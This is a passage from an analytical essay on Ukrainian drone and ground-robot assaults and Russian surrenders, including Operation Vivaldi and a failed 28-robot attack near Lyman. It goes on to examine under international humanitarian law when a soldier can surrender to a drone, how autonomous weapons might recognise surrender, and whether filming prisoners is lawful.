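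The Khartiia assault near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, doesn't fit the president's description either, because nobody reported a surrender. The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), based on interviews with the brigade's officers, describes around 30 ground and aerial drones, each with its own pilot, and just under 100 soldiers who planned, piloted and supported the attack after rehearsing it three times. But The Wall Street Journal, whose reporters watched footage of the assault, reported about 50 aerial drones alone. Infantry moved in afterwards, and a Khartiia spokesperson told the Journal that they found Russian corpses.

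In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade claimed the first confirmed successful assault by unmanned platforms alone, but Khartiia had announced one seven months earlier. In both cases infantry arrived only after the machines had done the fighting. The 3rd Brigade can fairly claim the first published case in which such an assault ended with prisoners. The two assaults are easy to confuse because each brigade has a robot unit called Deus Ex Machina. The Lowy Institute calls the Lyman capture "likely the first recorded" surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle, which is right only if the men with the cardboard sign surrendered to something other than a ground vehicle. They did follow a flying drone, but they were trying to stop a ground robot.

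Zelensky had his own reasons for retelling the story, since most of his speech is about Ukraine's arms industry and the security partnerships the country hopes to sign with Europe and the Gulf states. Experts told The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) that his claim was mainly a PR move. One, the military analyst Ivan Stupak, guessed that the position was small and secondary, though he also thought its capture might mark a significant shift. A dugout that yielded two prisoners fits his guess. But its defenders had already beaten off two ordinary assaults, so taking it mattered to the soldiers who would have had to attack it a third time.

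The president also said that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, and that each mission had saved a life. The claim about lives can't be right, because many of the missions delivered supplies, and a soldier who carries supplies to the front usually comes back. Compared with the number of missions, Ukraine has published very few surrenders to ground robots, no more than five.

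Robot assaults more often end in deaths than in surrenders. In late February 2026 Khartiia sent robots against a school in Kupiansk that Russian soldiers were using as an ammunition store and drone base. One robot fired thermobaric rockets, two more blew up, and the building collapsed on at least nine men, according to Andrii Kopach, the officer who planned the attack. He told the Times that an exploding drone killed one Russian who crawled out. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Clears Russian Position Near Kupiansk Using Only Robots*, which may describe the same attack, gives around ten dead. It also quotes Khartiia's reminder that the operation in the images took dozens of planners, operators, engineers and mechanics.

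### Operation Vivaldi

By autumn 2026 the claims had grown from two or three prisoners to hundreds. Ukraine's Third Army Corps said it had captured more than 250 Russians during Vivaldi, a counteroffensive in eastern Ukraine. The corps's commander, Andriy Biletskyi, said it had dropped robots with heavy guns from the air more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, CNN reports in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026). Operators in distant command centres then used the robots to attack from a direction the Russians didn't expect.

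The corps' video of the surrender shows Ukrainian soldiers closely guarding dozens of Russians as they walk through a forest in single file, then herding them together for a roll call. Some of the prisoners say they had eaten bark and grass and drunk from puddles. CNN could not verify the video or the number. But prominent Russian military bloggers were demanding explanations for the supply shortages and command failures that had led to the surrenders. They had no motive to invent a Russian defeat, so their complaints are decent evidence that a sizeable surrender took place, though not that it involved 250 men.

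Hunger accounts for more of these captures than robots do. NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026) reports that Petro Horbatenko, the corps' chief of staff, said the Russian units were surrounded and without adequate food or water. Robots probably helped cause this. Zinkevych, the officer from the July 2025 case, says robots handled up to 80% of supply runs and 90% of evacuations of the wounded during Vivaldi, as 24 Канал reports. But neither CNN nor NV describes any Russian surrendering to a robot. If the total is right, it equals about three or four weeks of captures at the 2025 rate and should be counted among ordinary mass surrenders by encircled troops.

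24 Канал wrote that the air-dropped robots advance autonomously to their targets, but CNN reported that operators control them from command centres.

### The assault that failed

In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported that the Third Army Corps had attacked near Lyman with 28 ground robots and no infantry. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relays their claim that 18 robots carried two anti-tank launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight were built to explode. The Russians said they had repelled the attack, and according to 24 Канал they credited FPV drones and explosives dropped from the air. Neither outlet mentions any prisoners.

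24 Канал nonetheless headlined this as the first assault in history to use only robots, although Khartiia had carried one out almost two years earlier. It may well be the largest so far with ground robots. The numbers come from the Russian side, which had an interest in making the attack it stopped sound formidable, but the result isn't much in dispute. Axe, a columnist sympathetic to Ukraine, concedes in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026) that the Russian drones won. He doubts the defeat will matter much, because Ukrainian factories are making tens of thousands of ground robots and a later attack of the same size could succeed.

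For that to happen, the robots will have to get through more often than they do now. A Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions ground robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five because of Russian drones and rough terrain. The side that stopped this attack by 28 robots was also the one that made it public. At the failure rate the officer gave, five or six of them would have arrived.

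## Whether a soldier can legally surrender to a machine

A Russian soldier who follows a Ukrainian drone is surrendering to the people who fly it. The lawyers who have written about these cases mostly accept that he can legally do so. They disagree about when he becomes legally protected from attack and what his captors owe him before he reaches their lines.

### The rule and its conditions

The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid soldiers to kill or wound an enemy who has laid down his arms, or has no means of defence left, and has "surrendered at discretion", meaning without conditions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Ukraine and Russia, prohibits orders that there be no survivors (Article 40) and attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, or "out of the fight" (Article 41).

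Article 41 protects a person from attack if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. The article also covers people whose condition the attacker should have recognised, so failing to look at the screen does not excuse a drone pilot.

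The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual sets stricter conditions, which David Wallace and Shane Reeves quote in their Lieber Institute article. A surrender must be genuine, clear and unconditional, and the other side must be able to accept it in the circumstances. In one of the manual's examples, a soldier fifty metres from an enemy position, with his unit still charging, can't throw down his weapon and expect the defenders to take him prisoner while they fight off the rest. But an army can't refuse a surrender merely because guarding the prisoner would be inconvenient.

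In *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023) dispute the feasibility condition because Article 41 doesn't contain it. They also object to the manual's word "offer" because it suggests that the enemy may decline. They are right about the text, and an American manual can't narrow Ukraine's or Russia's treaty obligations.

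Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, proposes a test that avoids part of this dispute. Under this test, a person surrenders if he does something that clearly shows he no longer intends to fight, the opposing force could reasonably have noticed it in the circumstances, and he submits unconditionally to his captor. It depends on what the enemy could see, whereas the US manual also considers what the enemy could do with a prisoner. The difference matters a good deal for drones, because a pilot can often see a soldier clearly but can't physically reach him.

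Buchan doesn't count a white flag as a recognised sign of surrender, because the United States and several other countries treat it as a request to negotiate. According to the British manual, though, a flag shown by one soldier or a small group has come to mean surrender in practice. A soldier who waves one at a drone would be wise to drop his rifle and raise his hands too.

### The dispute over aircraft

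During the Iraq War, the crew of a US Apache helicopter reported that two insurgents had got out of a truck wanting to surrender. A military lawyer advised that they "cannot surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets", and the crew killed them. The rationale is that surrender normally ends in capture, and a crew in the air can't capture anyone. By the same logic, a Russian soldier who follows a drone remains a lawful target until he reaches Ukrainian infantry.

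The scholar Adam Roberts called the advice "dogmatic and wrong" after leaked logs made it public in 2010, and Buchan agrees with him. The predominant approach is to decide case by case. Some attempts to surrender to aircraft are hopeless, such as the US manual's example of an anti-aircraft crew who fire at one plane and raise their hands seconds before a second one attacks. A quadcopter pilot, by contrast, can keep the drone hovering in front of a man, answer his gestures and lead him away.

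Wallace and Reeves note precedents from the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi soldiers surrendered to American Apache and Kiowa helicopters. Jasutis and colleagues describe the best-known drone case, in which several Iraqis on Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, signalled surrender to a US Navy Pioneer drone while it was inspecting damage from naval gunfire. This case is less well sourced, because they cite a Forbes column by David Axe, published on the day of the Ukrainian ministry's "Drones know" tweet, rather than a Navy record.

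If the Faylaka account is right, coalition troops then landed and took the men prisoner, so even a lawyer who thinks surrender requires capture by ground forces could accept this case. The helicopter cases are evidence that surrender to aircraft can work, but they don't establish that the crews thought the law required them to accept the surrenders.

### When protection starts and when captivity does

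Arranging a surrender through I Want to Live does not by itself protect a soldier. According to Wallace and Reeves, Ukrainian forces may still attack him while he waits with his unit for a chance to leave. He becomes hors de combat when he puts down his weapon on meeting the drone and follows it. He then stays protected until troops take him in, as long as he doesn't fight or try to escape.

In *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023), William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte compare a drone operator to a lone infantryman sent to collect a group of Russians. Few people would doubt that the Russians had surrendered once they obeyed him. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte argue that the operator likewise already has control, because he can see the surrendering soldier, respond to him and direct him. The drone doesn't need to be armed, since twenty soldiers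 could surrender to an unarmed medic.

If they are right, the man has "fallen into the power of the enemy" before any Ukrainian has touched him, and under the Third Geneva Convention that is when prisoner-of-war status begins. Both pairs of lawyers would forbid Ukrainians to shoot him on the walk. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte would also require Ukraine to feed, clothe and protect him and give him medical care from the moment he fell into its power.

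If a surrendering soldier has to walk for only an hour or two, the duty to feed him requires little more than water, which drone crews have dropped to several men anyway. The duty would matter much more if he had to hide between the armies for days. Ukraine would then have to try to supply him if he counted as a prisoner, but would only have to avoid attacking him if he were merely immune from attack.

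Whether the soldier counts as a prisoner matters less if he is wounded, because the First Geneva Convention requires armies to care for enemy wounded either way. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte ask whether Ukraine would have to send medics to him. It probably would not have to send them into a barrage. Jasutis and colleagues say that wounded men on a battlefield get treatment only once someone can give it safely.

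A surrendering soldier is hard to protect from gunfire. A second Ukrainian crew may not know that he is surrendering, so the operator's unit has to tell neighbouring units about him. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte raise this difficulty but don't solve it. The law also requires captors to avoid exposing prisoners to unnecessary danger, so if the soldier is already a prisoner, the operator must not lead him along a needlessly dangerous route.

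Ukraine can't stop Russian forces from firing at a soldier as he surrenders. It is also unclear whether a Russian who deliberately kills a surrendering comrade breaks the international rules on surrender. The Hague rule protects "an enemy". Article 41 protects any "person", but its heading also refers to an enemy. Russian criminal law may still treat the killing as murder.

### Anitin's walk and the cardboard sign

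Ruslan Anitin's surrender is a good case for applying these tests because the Journal described each stage. The pilots could lawfully attack him while he sheltered in the trench. His wounds didn't change that, because an injured soldier is hors de combat only if he can't defend himself, and Anitin could still move and use a radio.

Anitin's legal position changed when he stood up without his rifle, crossed his arms above his head and pleaded. Because this wasn't the standard gesture, a strict reader might call it a request for mercy and not a surrender. But the pilot, Boxer, understood it well enough to break off his attack, which is strong evidence that a reasonable opponent could have recognized it. Article 41 most plausibly protected Anitin from then on. Accepting his surrender was also feasible because Ukrainian infantry were close by. Dropping a grenade on him would then have broken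 the rule, even though nobody had yet told him to follow a drone. The Journal's account suggests that Boxer dropped his grenade short of Anitin on purpose, and if so, he followed the rule.

Once the soldier picked up the note and followed, Wallace and Reeves would consider him protected, and Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte would consider him a prisoner. Under the Apache lawyer's reasoning, he was still a valid target, even while he rested beside the armoured vehicle.

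Those rests matter because, according to Buchan, a soldier who surrenders must continue to submit. A captive who refuses reasonable orders can lose his protection, but a captor can't demand that he walk into danger. Buchan cites the British army's head of legal services during the Falklands War, who thought troops could order surrendering Argentines to come forward only if this didn't expose the Argentines to crossfire. So if Anitin had refused to leave cover during the shelling, the pilots couldn't have treated his refusal as a hostile act.

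Shrapnel also brought down one of the drones. If no other drone had been nearby, it would have been harder to argue that the Ukrainians controlled Anitin. Attacking him would still have been unlawful, because his protection depended on his own conduct. The same goes for a man who waits between the armies while an operator changes a drone's battery. Everyone would agree that Anitin was a prisoner by the time two soldiers had tied his hands.

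The cardboard sign of July 2025 expressed surrender more clearly than Anitin's gestures did, but its timing makes the case difficult because a second explosive robot was already on its way.

In the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks with plough blades filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had tried to surrender. The US government argued in a report that a soldier who fights until the last moment risks his enemy not noticing his surrender or not being able to halt an assault in time. That is a weaker excuse for a robot's operator, who can stop the machine without endangering himself. Once the crew had read the sign, they could no longer lawfully attack the two men. If they had missed it, the legality of an attack would have depended on whether they should have seen it.

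### A pilot with a one-way drone

An FPV pilot with no infantry nearby can't take a prisoner, and he can't drop a grenade elsewhere and keep watching. He has no duty to invite a surrender, however outmatched his target, so a soldier who runs or freezes remains a lawful target. Buchan adds that a person can be so completely in the enemy's power that attacking him is unlawful even without physical capture. If that applied to every unarmed man beneath a drone, much of the drone war would be illegal, and neither army acts as if it is.

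If a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands, and the drone pilot sees it, the pilot must steer away under Article 41 but doesn't have to capture him. Jasutis and colleagues quote a Harvard manual on air warfare, which requires a unit that can't escort its prisoners to release them unharmed. In their own example, a commander calls four guards back to the battle, and they must leave their 60 prisoners in a building, even though the prisoners may rejoin the enemy.

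The FPV pilot can direct the soldier towards Ukrainian lines, call in a quadcopter as the Khartiia Brigade did, or crash the drone where it will hurt nobody. If he crashes it, Ukraine loses the drone and may face the same soldier again the next day. The pilot could cite the US manual to argue that accepting the surrender wasn't feasible, but he doesn't need infantry to crash the drone harmlessly.

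A drone operator often won't see a surrender gesture in time, and a soldier who raises his hands in the last second may be too late. The ICRC's *International humanitarian law and the use of drones in armed conflict* warns that the low-resolution cameras on many FPV drones make it difficult to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

Recorded video could help settle what happened. *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack*, published by T4P, a Ukrainian initiative that documents war crimes, notes that the pilot's view of his target may help investigators establish what he knew.

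Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law*, written for Ukrainian operators and published in 2025, recommends that they use the machine to pass on surrender instructions where feasible. They should make every effort to avoid attacking anyone who has expressed an intention to surrender, and should suspend or cancel an attack if they doubt the target's status. These recommendations are not orders, but a pilot who followed them would break off the attack in most unclear cases.

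The pilot may also suspect a trick. Faking a surrender in order to kill is called perfidy, and it endangers everyone who surrenders afterwards. In Iraq in 2003, fighters who pretended to surrender killed US Marines in at least two ambushes, and American soldiers became much readier to shoot men who didn't surrender in the expected way. In 2001 the head of Sri Lanka's army said fake surrenders were the reason it took so few Tamil Tiger prisoners.

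A man with a hidden grenade can't hurt a pilot several kilometres away, though. The pilot can often wait, watch him take off his gear and look again, so suspicion alone is a weaker reason to strike from a drone than from a trench. The man could still hurt the infantry once he reaches them.

Ukrainian operators could commit perfidy too. If they dropped a note promising safety and then killed a soldier who obeyed it, they would be betraying trust they had deliberately invited. A unit that issues surrender instructions therefore can't safely argue that nobody can surrender to an aircraft.

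### Weapons that choose their own targets

In all of these cases a person decided whether to attack. An autonomous weapon would have to recognise surrender by itself.

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that recognising surrender is harder for software than recognising a soldier. The software would have to detect that a man had dropped his weapon, left cover and raised his hands, perhaps through smoke. It would also have to infer his intent, because the meaning of these signals depends on the situation.

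Sparrow considers several remedies, including human permission for each attack and "surrender beacons", and concludes that none is likely to succeed entirely. His argument is about ethics, not law. He objects less to weapons on a "tight leash", which have little time to act independently between launch and impact, than to weapons that roam for long periods.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies that the law requires a surrendering soldier to make his intention clear, so his enemy doesn't have to infer it. It argues that raised hands and discarded weapons are visible patterns that machines can reliably recognise, and that some existing systems can already do this.

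The reply is largely right about perception, since computer vision has improved greatly since 2015, but it is less convincing about context. Software trained to look for raised hands could miss Anitin's gestures or the cardboard sign. A more general AI model could read the sign, but it would have to do so on the drone's own hardware, within seconds, and then call off the attack.

The same article argues that the law expects less of remote fighters, such as pilots and artillerymen, because they know less about their targets. This makes sense for a gunner firing at a map reference, but less sense for a camera drone hovering over one man. An army that chose a weapon unable to recognise surrender would also struggle to excuse killing a surrendering soldier by citing that limitation.

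Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers, which is a fair standard. UN investigators have documented many soldiers who recognised a surrender and killed the man anyway. Better software might prevent some of those killings, but a commander who wanted no prisoners could also switch off its ability to recognise surrender.

The ICRC wants new binding rules on autonomous weapons, partly because the weapons may misread signs of surrender. Geneva Call recommends meaningful human control over both the choice of target and the moment of attack. It also recommends a safe mode, such as shutting down or returning to base, if the operator loses contact. A drone that locked on to a man and kept going after jamming cut its radio link would be on Sparrow's tight leash, but it would fail Geneva Call's standard because nobody could call it off if the man raised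 his hands.

### Filming prisoners

Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention requires a captor to protect prisoners from violence, intimidation, insults and "public curiosity". Humanitarian lawyers generally read this as a ban on publishing images that identify individual prisoners, with narrow exceptions.

Article 13 applies once a man is a prisoner, so the dispute about control affects which footage it covers. If Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte are right, he is already a prisoner while a brigade's drone films him crossing a field, and Article 13 covers that footage. If his captivity begins only at the trench, it covers only what the Ukrainians film afterwards. Russian authorities could identify him from either part, so a careful unit would treat both as covered.

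Footage of a distant figure with no visible face raises little legal difficulty. Close footage is riskier because it can show who the man is, and pilots often have to fly close to read his gestures. The Luhansk Border Department identified Maksat Meredov regardless of picture quality when it published his name, age and nationality, which is hard to reconcile with the protection of prisoners from public curiosity in Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention.

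Filmed interviews raise the same problem even when the prisoner consents, because the Convention doesn't let prisoners renounce their rights, and a man under guard may not feel free to refuse. The Convention doesn't bind newspapers directly, but Ukraine is responsible for the access it gives them.

Article 13 does not prohibit a unit from recording a surrender. The recording may protect the prisoner by documenting that he reached his captors alive and unhurt. Geneva Call's checklist includes storing the video. A brigade could keep the original for investigators and publish a copy with the prisoner's face blurred and name removed. Russian soldiers could learn just as much about how to surrender from that copy.
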